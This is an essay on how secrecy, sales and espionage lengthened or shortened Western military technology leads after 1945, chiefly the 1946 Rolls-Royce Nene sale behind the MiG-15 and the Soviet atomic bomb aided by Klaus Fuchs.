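# Military technology leads kept or lost through secrecy since 1945, and what they teach about AI

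## What a technology lead is and how secrecy can lengthen it

Since 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and other states have competed in weapons, codebreaking and computing, and each has tried to stay ahead partly by keeping its knowledge secret from rivals. Some leads lasted decades, while others ended within a few years because a government sold the technology, a spy passed it on, soldiers captured an example, or the rival's own scientists worked it out. Governments and companies now face a similar choice about how much of their knowledge of advanced AI to publish, sell or hide.

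A technology lead is the time between one side having a working capability and a rival having an equivalent one. If one air force flies a new kind of bomber in 1950 and its rival flies a match for it in 1954, the lead was four years. Secrecy affects the lead only when it changes one of those two dates. A country can have a long lead without secrecy if its rival lacks the factories to build an equivalent. Arvin Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information*, a handbook on American practice that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts online, that keeping information secret "buys time" but an adversary will usually get it in the end.

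### What there is to hide

How long a government can keep a secret depends a good deal on what kind of secret it is. The physicist Louis Ridenour explained the basic division to a US Senate committee in 1946, in testimony that appears in FAS's *Subjective and Objective Secrets*. He said that if he thought of a number and told no one, nobody else could find it out, but if he kept secret how much uranium-235 a bomb needs, other people could still measure it. The date of an invasion is the first kind of secret, and a fact of nature is the second. Secrecy about a fact of nature can delay a rival's discovery of it but not prevent it.

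The hardest secret to keep about a new weapon is that it can be built. An announcement, a test that foreign instruments detect or a single use in war reveals it. That knowledge is valuable to a rival, who can then spend heavily without fear that the weapon is impossible. FAS's *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* notes that in 1982 a panel of the US National Academies called a technology's existence probably the most important fact about it.

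The principle is the idea in physics or mathematics that makes a technology work. Spies and published papers can carry it abroad, but a rival may also discover it independently through its own research. FAS adds that others are less likely to independently discover a revolutionary advance than an evolutionary one.

The design is the specific dimensions, materials and layout that turn the principle into an object. A rival can buy the design, steal the drawings, or reverse engineer it by taking apart a finished example to work out how to make one. Knowing which design works saves many failed attempts. One American estimate from 1977 put the cost of developing a warhead against hardened structures at about $10 million, and the cost to an adversary who knew the American solutions at about $2 million. The adversary's cost is a guess rather than a record of actual spending.

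The manufacturing process is harder to learn from an example of the product. Rivals can examine a finished part to find its shape and material, but often not the temperatures, order of steps and small fixes needed to make thousands of them. They learn these from engineers who spy or emigrate, from licences and machine tools they buy, or by trial and error. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime American bomb project, told Congress in 1945 that the skill of American workers and managers was the largest class of atomic secret. He said he did not think anyone else would have it "in a hurry", but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

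Some of what Groves had in mind was tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and that documents do not fully convey. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Michael Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers about it, yet laboratories elsewhere often could not build one without help from somebody who had worked with Lawrence.

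Dennis's example from weapons is the Livermore laboratory, which the US government set up in 1952 as a second centre for bomb design. Its designers had access to everything Los Alamos, the first centre, had written down, yet their first two test devices failed. A lack of tacit knowledge is probably not the whole explanation, since the Livermore group was also trying new materials and deliberately different designs, which might have failed in experienced hands too. Dennis concludes that lacking such knowledge rarely stops a programme, but makes the work slower and more expensive and early failures more common.

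Keeping documents secret has little effect on the spread of tacit knowledge, because a rival gets it by hiring people or repeating the work. The leader can also lose this knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if bomb designers stopped work and trained no successors, anyone returning to nuclear weapons later would partly have to reinvent them. Tacit knowledge does not always stay tacit. Dennis points to PCR, a method for copying DNA, which at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands" but which laboratories can now do with a machine they buy.

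Finally, a government may want to hide that it is using a capability, especially one that exploits a rival's weakness, such as a cipher that the rival trusts. Like Ridenour's number, this kind of secret cannot be discovered through research. The rival learns of it from a spy or a leak, or by noticing that the other side is suspiciously well informed. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a podcast from the security-studies journal *International Security*, a speaker sorted such capabilities by whether the holder has others that do the same job, and by how long the rival would need to close the gap once it knew. A unique capability that the rival could counter quickly, say with a software patch, belongs among the most closely guarded secrets. But as Thomas Mahnken points out in *Selective Disclosure*, a rival that doesn't know about a weapon will not take it into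 account, and may start a war that it would otherwise have avoided.

### From knowing to having

A rival with a complete set of drawings still has to build what they show. How fast it can do so depends on its absorptive capacity, which is its ability to use knowledge, given its people, industry and equipment. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* is 2014 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. It attributes China's improving weapons to the combination of foreign technology, acquired through trade and espionage, and factories that had become good enough to use it. According to the testimony, Chinese applied research was not yet sufficient by itself to build modern weapons, except in a few fields such as missiles.

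Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, think this side of the problem has grown. Imperial Germany could build a match for Britain's battleship *Dreadnought*, but China, when they wrote, was struggling to bring its fighters up to the American standard. They conclude that imitation no longer saves time or money. This seems to conflict with the warhead estimate of $2 million against $10 million. They could both be right if the warhead estimate applies to one solved problem inside a weapon the rival can otherwise build, while Gilli and Gilli's conclusion applies to a whole aircraft that depends on thousands of solved problems working together.

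A simple sum puts these pieces together. It is a device for exposition and not a published model:

catch-up time = min(time to independent discovery, time to leak) + time to build

A rival's catch-up time is the time it needs to learn how to make a weapon plus the time it needs to build it, counted from the day the leader works out the method. The rival can learn the method through its own research or through a leak, so the learning time is whichever of these is shorter. A leak here means any route by which the knowledge leaves the leader, including sale, capture and spying. When Britain sold jet engines to the Soviet Union in the 1940s, for instance, it chose to cut the time to leak to almost zero. The lead is the catch-up time minus the time the leader took to get from the method to a working weapon.

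Secrecy delays leaks. It may also delay independent discovery by hiding which of several approaches works, or that there is anything worth looking for. It does not lengthen the time an adversary needs to build the technology. Governments that want to do that need other tools, and FAS names export controls as the way to keep industrial skills and strategic materials from an adversary.

Secrecy also slows the people who keep it, because their own colleagues cannot read, check or build on the work. So there is a subtraction to make:

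net gain = delay imposed on the rival − delay suffered by the leader

Suppose a country invents a method for making a new torpedo battery. It needs two years to turn the method into a working battery, and its rival, with weaker industry, needs four. The rival would take eight years to find the method on its own. If the inventors publish, the rival has the method after one year and the battery after five, so the lead is three years. If they keep the method secret, a spy steals it after five years and the rival has the battery after nine. Secrecy also slows the inventors by a year, so they have the battery after three years and the lead is six. Secrecy has therefore delayed the rival by four years and lengthened the lead by three.

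Now change one number. The rival's laboratories are already close, and would find the method by themselves within a year.

| Years from the leader's discovery | Rival learns the method | Rival ready | Leader ready | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival far behind, open | 1 (publication) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Rival far behind, secret | 5 (spy) | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Rival close, open | 1 (publication) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
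| Rival close, secret | 1 (own research) | 5 | 3 | 2 |

When the rival is that close, secrecy doesn't delay it at all, and the year the leader loses shortens the lead. FAS's *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?* similarly warns officials that classifying information an adversary can get through straightforward work of its own may harm American development more than the adversary's.

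In real cases, how much secrecy lengthens a lead depends on how long discovery and leaks take, and experienced people have disagreed about that. In 1970 a Pentagon advisory group, the Defense Science Board's task force on secrecy, thought that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years and that one year was more realistic. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American war research, had told newspaper editors in 1948 that the idea that no secret keeps for long "flies in the face of the facts", and cited the years the United States had kept its work on detecting submarines secret. FAS treats these as differences of opinion. The difference changes the result in the torpedo example, because if the spy needs one year instead of five, secrecy gains nothing against the distant rival either.

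As a rough guide, the handbook estimates that the chance of a secret reaching an adversary rises in proportion to the number of people who know it. The risk of an outsider overhearing colleagues' conversations seems to rise with the square of that number, so doubling a project's staff would quadruple that risk. The leaders of the wartime bomb project used a rule of thumb for independent discovery when they chose what to put in the Smyth Report, their public account of August 1945. They allowed the release of anything that about 15 competent scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory could find within a year. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from them, openly accepted "a measure of slowdown in our own progress" from secrecy, so long as unfriendly nations had to do the work themselves.

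### How the United States classifies information

The main American instrument of secrecy is classification, the legal marking of information so that only cleared people may see it. Most of the rules come from presidential orders, which FAS's *Secrecy*, a history from the 1990s, traces from President Truman's order of 1951. President Eisenhower settled on three levels in 1953, and President Obama kept them in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) publishes. Officials mark information Confidential if they can reasonably expect its release to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. A cleared reader must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that his or her work requires that particular information. The need-to-know rule allows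 compartmentalisation, in which secret work is divided so that each person sees only the part he or she needs. Where the normal limits look too weak, a handful of senior officials can create a special access programme, which has tighter limits on access and which the order requires them to keep reasonably small. The order also bars officials from classifying basic research that has no clear connection with national security, and normally caps secrecy at 25 years.

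Congress created a separate legal category for nuclear information, Restricted Data, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the Department of Energy (DOE) still uses the definition in the 1954 Act. According to DOE's *Restricted Data*, the category covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is "born classified", meaning that it is secret without any official having to decide so. It has no release date because the Atomic Energy Commission held that nobody could set a practical time limit. Secrecy can continue after a lead over a rival has ended. The Soviet Union mastered uranium enrichment long ago, as FAS notes, but the United States went on classifying its own methods to keep them from countries without the bomb.

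## Britain's sale of jet engines and the MiG-15

In 1946 Rolls-Royce was making the Nene, the most powerful jet engine of its day, and a smaller engine called the Derwent. By the start of 1948 Britain had sold the Soviet Union 55 of these engines. Soviet engineers took them apart and copied them, and their version of the Nene powered the MiG-15, a fighter that American and British forces faced in the Korean War. British ministers later gave a rare numerical estimate of how much of its lead the country had lost through the sale.

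### The Soviet order and the British decision

In the spring of 1946, without even an informal inquiry beforehand, Moscow ordered 20 Nene and Derwent jet engines and asked for the manufacturing rights. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, it warned that a refusal would harm relations and end any hope of buying Soviet timber, which Britain badly needed. A. R. W. Low, a junior supply minister in the later Conservative government, gave the fullest official account of what followed in a parliamentary debate on 23 June 1953 (Hansard, 1953). In July 1946 the Labour government classed the manufacturing rights of all jet engines as secret and refused to sell them. For some months it also withheld an export licence for the engines on security grounds, but it gave way in the autumn after Soviet pressure.

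The prime minister, Clement Attlee, made the final decision. His foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, warned him that the Soviets might be producing copies within three to five years, and exclaimed at one meeting, "How mad we are!" The Air Ministry was less worried. Rolls-Royce was already working on far more powerful engines and was confident of staying well ahead of any customer. Britain was also deep in debt after the war, and Attlee's government had offered to sell any Royal Air Force aircraft to any country that could pay. Popular accounts tend to blame Sir Stafford Cripps, who was responsible for exports as President of the Board of Trade. The National Interest's *How a British Turbojet Allowed Russia's MiG-15 to Fight the Air Force*, for example, says he seems not to have grasped how tense relations had become.

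Rolls-Royce got permission to sell the Soviet Union ten Nene jet engines in September 1946 and 15 more in March 1947, the minister of supply, George Strauss, told the Commons in November 1948 (Hansard, 1948). Another of his answers shows that deliveries ran from December 1946 to January 1948 and that two Soviet inspectors checked the final assembly, testing and packing (Hansard, 1948). Nearly all the engines had gone by December 1947, when the two countries agreed to exchange British machinery for Soviet grain, and they were not part of that deal. In March 1948 the government banned further exports of aero engines to the Soviet Union.

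Labour ministers defended the sale by saying that the engines were no longer on the secret list. A junior minister said in Hansard (1948) that the Nene had moved to the "open" list in the normal way once its development was far enough along, and that refusing a licence would have gone against the export policy of the time. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because open listing only allowed people to publish an engine's characteristics and performance. It did not release the drawings or manufacturing data, or give anyone the right to export the engine. The defence minister, A. V. Alexander, said in Hansard (1949) that engines off the secret list still needed an export licence, and that the government restricted exports where security required it. The government could therefore have refused the sale in 1946, and for several months it did.

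### How many engines

Accounts of the sale give different numbers. Strauss told the Commons in February 1949 that Britain had sold 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents (Hansard, 1949), which matches the total of 55 that ministers gave throughout. The figure of 35 Nenes comes from Flight International's summary of Low's 1953 speech, but Hansard's record of the same speech has 25. The magazine probably made a mistake, since 35 Nenes and 30 Derwents would make 65 engines, a total no minister claimed.

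MAPS Air Museum's *Kilmov VK 1F* (2024) gives the number of Nenes as 40 but cites no source. Grace's Guide, a reference site on British industry, has the right number but says Britain gave the engines away as a gesture of goodwill. Strauss told Parliament that Rolls-Royce sold them under a commercial contract.

### What the buyers had, and what they still had to work out

Soviet engineers already had experience with jet propulsion by 1946. The state had paid for research on it since 1932, partly because it needed people in the country with tacit knowledge of the subject, as the economic historian Mark Harrison argues in *The Soviet market for inventions*. The Red Army had also captured two types of German jet engine, the Jumo 004 and the BMW 003, and Soviet factories made copies that powered the first Soviet jet fighters, the Yak-15 and the MiG-9. But the German engines wore out quickly,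 partly because wartime Germany had been short of rare metals, and they gave too little thrust for the next generation of fighters. The TR-1, an engine by the Soviet designer Arkhip Lyulka, was a disappointment.

The most detailed account of the copying is Placha Hetman's *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45* (2020), an enthusiast's history that cites no documents, so its figures need some caution. By its account, the Soviet Council of Ministers approved the purchase in June 1946, and a delegation toured British engine and aircraft factories that December. The delegation included the engine designer Vladimir Klimov, the metallurgist S. T. Kishkin and Artem Mikoyan, whose design bureau made the MiGs. A secret decision to copy the engines followed on 15 February 1947, before most of them had arrived.

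Soviet engineers could not see from the engines how far Rolls-Royce let each dimension vary before rejecting a part, but with 25 Nenes to measure they could make a fair guess. The hardest part to match was the turbine blade, which in the Derwent sat in gas at about 850°C while the shaft turned 15,000 times a minute. Rolls-Royce used Nimonic 80, a nickel-chromium alloy developed in Britain to resist creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load. Soviet metallurgists found a substitute that withstood the heat but stretched much faster. Their blades lengthened in service and damaged the turbine, and the factory rejected more than 30% of its blade castings.

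The Soviet copy of the Derwent, the RD-500, first ran on 31 December 1947. Klimov's team had adapted the design to Soviet factories, with a simpler fuel system and nine combustion chambers instead of ten, but these changes made the fuel burn unevenly and the chambers crack. The engine passed a 100-hour test in September 1948, though few engines in service lasted that long between overhauls, and it gave about a tenth less thrust than the British original. With practice, the labour needed to build an RD-500 fell from some 20,000 hours for early engines to 4,700 by March 1949.

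It is less clear whether the Soviets also had British drawings. The Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500* says that technical documentation came with the engines, while Placha Hetman says that Soviet intelligence obtained it. Low told Parliament that Britain kept the manufacturing rights secret and did not sell them. The museum and Low could both be right if the documentation was only the handbooks a customer needs to run and service the engines. Soviet intelligence may have obtained documentation, but Placha Hetman gives no evidence that it did, and the trouble with blades and combustion chambers suggests that Soviet engineers were working out a good deal for themselves.

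### From the Nene to Korea

The copy of the Nene was called the RD-45, after the Moscow factory that made it, and at first it had the same faults as the RD-500. Klimov's bureau then enlarged the combustion chambers and turbine to let more air through, and the resulting engine, the VK-1, gave about a fifth more thrust than the Nene. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the US Air Force, told a secret Senate hearing in 1951 that the Soviet engine was much better than the one Britain had sold, and better than any American jet engine then available.

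According to Placha Hetman, the MiG-15 first flew on 30 December 1947. Low said that it had reached Soviet squadrons by October 1949, and that an almost exact copy of the Nene was in quantity production. The MiG appeared over Korea in the autumn of 1950. It was about 100 miles an hour faster than the American F-80C and could outclimb it, and the F-80s could not protect the B-29 bombers they escorted. In April 1951 MiGs shot down three B-29s without loss, despite an escort of about a hundred fighters, and the Americans gave up daylight bombing for less accurate night raids. The US Air Force sent its newest fighter, the F-86 Sabre, which was roughly equal to the MiG. American pilots came out ahead, probably because they were better trained, though the two sides' claims of aircraft shot down differ widely.

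Captured engines confirmed that the MiG-15's engine was based on a British design. Nigel Birch, the air under-secretary, told the Commons in November 1951 that parts taken from MiG-15s came from copies of the Nene, some of them developed to give more thrust (Hansard, 1951).

### Five years, less two

The two official estimates date from 1953. On 27 April the minister of supply, Duncan Sandys, said that in his opinion the sale had cut Britain's lead in these engines by about two years (Hansard, 1953). In the June debate Low confirmed this and said Britain had been about five years ahead in jet engines in 1946, but three years or less ahead in this type of engine by 1949.

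The two figures may not be independent of each other. A five-year lead in 1946 means that the Soviet Union, working alone, would have caught up in about 1951. Its copies were in squadron service in 1949, which is two years sooner:

1946 + 5 = 1951, and 1951 − 1949 = 2

Neither minister explained how he arrived at two years, and the figure may come only from this subtraction. If so, it depends entirely on a guess about when Soviet engineers would have built an equally good engine without help. The sale gave them one a year sooner if they would have managed it in 1950, and four years sooner if it would have taken them until 1953.

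The dates of the sale are more certain. The first engines left Britain in December 1946 and Soviet squadrons had copies by October 1949, so the Soviet Union took about two years and ten months to go from receiving a finished engine to having fighters in service with it. Bevin's guess of three to five years was slightly too long. If the official estimate of a five-year lead is roughly right, more than half of that lead was in manufacturing.

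The estimates also came from politicians with a case to make. Sandys and Low were Conservatives attacking a Labour decision, and Low did not say who had made the five-year estimate. Emanuel Shinwell, a former Labour defence minister, said in 1951 that intelligence officials had told him the opposite of what Birch reported. Arthur Woodburn, also Labour, said specialists at the Ministry of Supply thought the Russians could have learned nothing new from the engines. The captured parts make Woodburn's claim hard to believe, and Birch said his own answer rested on intelligence advice and that the ministry had vetted it carefully. It seems safe to say that the sale shortened the lead, and that two years is an informed guess at how much.

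### Stories about the sale

A Soviet metallurgist visited a British factory, and Soviet inspectors spent months around the engines in 1947. In the best-known story, a visitor wore soft-soled shoes so that metal shavings would stick to them and metallurgists at home could identify the turbine alloy. Neither Placha Hetman's account of the metallurgist's visit nor Strauss's answer about the inspectors mentions shoes. The trick would also have been nearly pointless, since every engine Britain delivered had a full set of blades made of the alloy. The Soviets struggled to make a metal as good and to cast it without flaws, and shavings could not have helped with that.

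There is no good evidence that Stalin asked "What fool will sell us his secrets?" when his engineers suggested buying the Nene, though he may have said something of the kind. The National Interest repeats the quotation only as hearsay, then reports that Klimov travelled to Britain and found the government surprisingly willing. The documents show a different order of events. Rolls-Royce signed the first contract in August 1946, according to Hansard (1948), four months before the delegation arrived, and by then the government had already resisted the sale for months.

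According to a third story, Whitney Straight, the deputy chairman of Rolls-Royce, discovered on a visit to Beijing in 1958 that the MiG-15's engine was an unlicensed copy, and tried to claim about £200 million from the Soviet government. Placha Hetman says the claim failed. Straight may well have seen the engine in Beijing, but he cannot have discovered the copying there, because Birch had announced it in the House of Commons seven years earlier.

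According to a rumour at the time, improvements made in British factories appeared on Soviet engines within a month. A Conservative councillor repeated it at a party meeting in 1953, and Sandys rejected it in Parliament, although it suited the Conservatives' case.

### Was it a mistake?

The Labour MP George Wigg, who opened the June 1953 debate, argued that it was unfair to judge a 1946 decision by what everyone knew in 1953. The war had ended less than a year before the Soviet request, and many people hoped for a settled peace. Low replied that Winston Churchill had foreseen the trouble in his speech at Fulton, Missouri, in March 1946. Bevin's warning is better evidence against Wigg, because it came from inside the government that approved the sale and was specifically about copying.

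Wigg's stronger argument was that other countries were getting the Nene anyway. The American firm Pratt & Whitney began building it under licence in 1947, and Hispano-Suiza held the French licence. By February 1949 Britain had exported jet aircraft to nine countries, including Argentina, India and Sweden (Hansard, 1949). Stewart (1953), in *The MIG Mystery*, thought that anyone could infer the design and performance of the MiG's engine from the French firm's published development of the Nene. If the Soviets could have obtained a Nene through France within a year or two, the sale did less harm than the ministers said. Low answered that the Soviets had in fact learned the design from the engines Britain sold them. That is true, but it does not show what they would have done without those engines.

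The sale's defenders also said that it had led Soviet engineers away from more promising German designs. The Nene was a centrifugal engine, which flings air outwards to compress it. The German engines were axial, so air passed straight through them, and axial engines can be narrower for the same power. Low found no sign that the Soviets had cut back their axial work, and they certainly continued some of it after the sale. The CIA's *Turbojet and Turboprop Development Project at Zavod No. 2, Kuybyshev* reports that engineers there finished improving the BMW 003 in August 1947, but stopped work on a later BMW engine in autumn 1948.

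The Air Ministry had expected to stay ahead by moving to better engines, and Britain guarded those more carefully. In February 1949 Strauss promised that it would not sell the Soviet Union the Avon, its new axial engine, or any other jet engine. Selling an older engine while protecting its successor is a reasonable policy if the successor is ready in time, but Britain's was not ready for the Korean War. British forces there had no fighter as good as the MiG-15, and the only Western fighter that could match it was American.

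The sale also made the United States trust Britain less. *The Surly Bonds* (2005), by the historian Jeffrey Engel, treats it as the first of several disputes with Washington over aviation exports that held back British manufacturers in particular. When the news broke, Robert Lovett, the American under-secretary of state, told the British ambassador that another such sale could affect other matters between the two governments. In the early 1950s Britain wanted to export the Comet, the first jet airliner, with Avon engines, and American diplomats tried to stop it because they feared the Soviets would copy the Avon too. *We are not concerned who the buyer is* (Engel, 2000) describes an argument that lasted nearly two years and worsened London's view of the Americans. The dispute became moot in 1954, when a series of crashes grounded the Comet. That May, Soviet bombers flew over Moscow with axial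 engines that looked more powerful than the Comet's, and Soviet engineers had built them without an Avon to copy.

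## How the nuclear lead was lost to spies and independent discovery

Britain sold its jet engines to the Soviet Union, but the United States tried hard to keep the atomic bomb to itself. During the war the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, opened its scientists' letters, listened to their telephone calls and let most of them see only their own part of the work. In 1946 Congress made nearly all nuclear information secret. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

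Britain, France and China followed. All five countries first built an atomic bomb, which gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Each then built a hydrogen (or thermonuclear) bomb, which uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light atoms, and can release many times more energy. The dates below come from MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), and the gaps are calculated from them.

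| Country | Work began | First fission test | Years after the US | First thermonuclear test | Years from fission to fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | – | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 3 |

Going by these dates, the American lead over the Soviet Union was four years for the atomic bomb and one year for the hydrogen bomb. One year understates the hydrogen bomb lead, though, because the Soviet bomb of 1953 was of a more limited kind than the American one.

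### What reached Moscow

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had taken refuge in Britain, came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British delegation. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, drew him into discussions on every side of the work, so he knew more than most of his colleagues. In a later statement, which appears in the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*, he listed what he had handed over at one meeting. The first item was the whole problem of making an atomic bomb, as he then understood it. In June 1945 he drove to Santa Fe and gave a courier a description and detailed diagram of the type of bomb that the Americans tested in July and dropped on Nagasaki in August.

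Like Fuchs, the British physicist Alan Nunn May, who worked in Canada, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) guessed that perhaps ten other Western scientists did so undetected. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, includes a September 1944 letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, mentioned a new batch of about 3,000 pages of intelligence. A physicist who joined the Soviet office for atomic espionage after the war found about 10,000 pages in its safes, most of them from classified American reports.

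The Manhattan Project's security staff did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos, despite all their surveillance (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). Fuchs came under suspicion only in 1949, after American codebreakers had read some wartime Soviet cables. He confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test.

The United States also gave a good deal away on purpose. The Smyth Report of August 1945 named the two materials the project had made for its bombs and described in general terms how it made them, but not how the Nagasaki bomb worked. American officials wanted an informed public debate and hoped to prevent wild speculation. The more cautious British government was alarmed. The report was useful in Moscow partly because it was public. Michael Gordin points out in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), his history of the first Soviet test, that only a few senior scientists could see the stolen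 papers, while anyone on the Soviet project could read Smyth.

### How much time the spies saved

Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, received Fuchs's material in the second half of 1945. His group was already working on its own bomb but decided that copying the American one was safer. The copy took four years, a little longer than the Manhattan Project had needed to build the original. When Khariton asked for 70 people for his new laboratory, officials wondered why he wanted so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. By his account, Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work", because his team had to redo all the calculations and experiments. The team found the engineering harder than the physics, and in 1948 the government put a general with long experience in mechanical engineering in charge of it.

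Khariton had a reputation to defend. In the 1990s, former intelligence officers claimed that their agents were behind the Soviet success, which angered the scientists so much that they published the secret record of their work. According to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, the scientists freely admitted that the stolen papers had saved them from following wrong approaches, but said the papers had left many questions for them to answer.

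Writers outside Russia also disagree about how much the spies helped. A 2019 New Statesman review of Frank Close's biography of Fuchs attributed the 1949 test largely to Fuchs, though Close, a physicist, takes a more nuanced view. The Federation of American Scientists reported estimates that the spies together saved the Soviet Union about two years. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, which would make the saving two or three years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb of its own design in 1951, but this only weakly supports the earlier date, because Khariton's team had by then learned from building the copy.

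Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, has argued that the spies may have saved less time than people suppose, because a shortage of uranium held the Soviet project back. The Soviet Union still had to find and refine ore and build reactors. Its first plutonium-producing reactor started up in June 1948, and the test came soon after the reactor had made enough plutonium for a bomb. If Khariton had finished his design a year earlier, he would have had no plutonium for it. But the stolen papers also covered reactors and materials, so they probably sped up some of that work too. Two years seems a fair middle estimate of the time saved, though nobody can check it.

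### The test that came early

The American government's own forecast of the first Soviet bomb was badly wrong. In 1946, CIA analysts expected it between 1950 and 1953 (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). In December 1947 they doubted that the Soviet Union could have a bomb before 1953, and by July 1948 they had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. British intelligence had done somewhat better with a forecast of January 1951.

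Most of the gap of almost four years seems to come from a mistake about uranium, not from time saved by spies. Before the war geologists had found little good ore in the Soviet Union, and the United States and Britain had bought up most of the rich ore elsewhere, so the analysts underestimated the Soviet supply. But Soviet miners were working poorer deposits in the Urals that were good enough. The analysts trusted the geology despite a strong hint that they were wrong. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure could only be meant for making uranium metal, and the amount pointed to far more uranium than the analysts thought the Soviets had.

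American intelligence analysts had also based their timetable on the Manhattan Project. In June 1947 they calculated that if Soviet scientists worked as fast as the Americans had, the first Soviet bomb could not come before January 1950. The Soviet team finished sooner, with help from the Smyth Report, the stolen papers and some captured German specialists. Steury adds that the team had the "incalculable advantage" of being certain that a bomb would work.

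The Soviet government tried to keep its own bomb secret. The United States had begun routinely sampling the air for signs of foreign tests only in the spring of 1949, according to the National Security Archive, but that was early enough to detect radioactive traces of the Soviet test. President Truman announced the test on 23 September, which seems to have shocked the Soviet leaders, who, according to the History News Network, did not know the Americans could detect one.

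### Knowing that a bomb works

The largest disclosure about the atomic bomb was its use on Hiroshima. British and American physicists had been confident that a bomb would work, but most of their French, German and Soviet colleagues had been much less sure, and the German and Soviet governments had not thought it likely enough to justify spending on the American scale.

Stalin's behaviour is the best evidence of how much it mattered to know that an atomic bomb would work. His scientists had thousands of pages of stolen reports by the autumn of 1944, yet the Soviet project stayed small. After Hiroshima he gave it the highest priority, and his government mobilised people and factories across the country. He already knew from the stolen papers what the Americans were trying to do, and the explosion proved that it could be done. He had other reasons to act, since the bomb was also a threat and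 the end of the war freed resources. But the stolen information alone had evidently not been enough to make him give the project priority.

Proof that a weapon works also saves effort. Khariton's group knew that a plutonium bomb had gone off, so it could concentrate on plutonium at first, whereas the Americans had pursued two materials at once in case one failed. Later tests encouraged other countries. Many people in France had thought only a superpower could build the bomb until Britain tested one in 1952. Two years later, the French government committed to building its own. China's 1964 test showed poorer countries that they could build a bomb without first becoming great industrial powers.

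### Britain after the McMahon Act

Britain lost access to American nuclear secrets after helping to produce them. Two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had shown in 1940 that a bomb was feasible, and more than twenty British scientists later worked at Los Alamos. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act) ended the collaboration. Britain began its own project in 1947 and, like the Soviet Union, decided to copy the Nagasaki bomb.

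The British had agreed to leave their written records at Los Alamos, so members of the mission wrote a working manual from memory, which they hoped would spare them from repeating the laborious American work. Fuchs was especially helpful because he had been spying for the Soviet Union. He remembered more than anyone else and, unlike his colleagues, had taken papers away with him. For a while he was helping both Britain and the Soviet Union copy the same bomb.

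The manual saved the British team less work than it had hoped. The mission's members could list the parts of the bomb and explain its principle, but none of them had worked on every part, and knowing what a finished part should be like was not enough to make it. They had to repeat experiments whose results were still in New Mexico. Plans made in 1944 had allowed for fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon alone. The team also gave up on an exact copy because it thought the American way of loading the bomb was unsafe, and it changed the design in 1950 and again in 1951. It tested the bomb in October 1952.

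Britain took five years to build a bomb with people who had worked on the original, while the Soviet Union took four with only documents. Britain had less money for producing bomb material, and other government departments were reluctant to release skilled staff, whereas Stalin's project had priority for all resources. This difference in priority seems to have outweighed the difference in experience. The McMahon Act almost certainly delayed Britain by denying it American data, but it had little effect on the Soviet Union, since Fuchs had handed over the diagram a year before Congress passed the act. The United States resumed sharing weapon information with Britain after Congress amended the law in 1958, by which time Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

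### Can a design teach someone to build a bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge, and the British experience is part of their case. They reasoned that if drawings and physics were enough, a country that had these and the necessary material could build a bomb without much trouble. Their evidence comes from the first bomb project, interviews with American weapon designers and later nuclear programs.

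The physicists who started the Manhattan Project expected designing the bomb to be the easy part. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the Los Alamos laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, who spent much of their time on practical problems that nobody had foreseen, such as casting and shaping unfamiliar metals.

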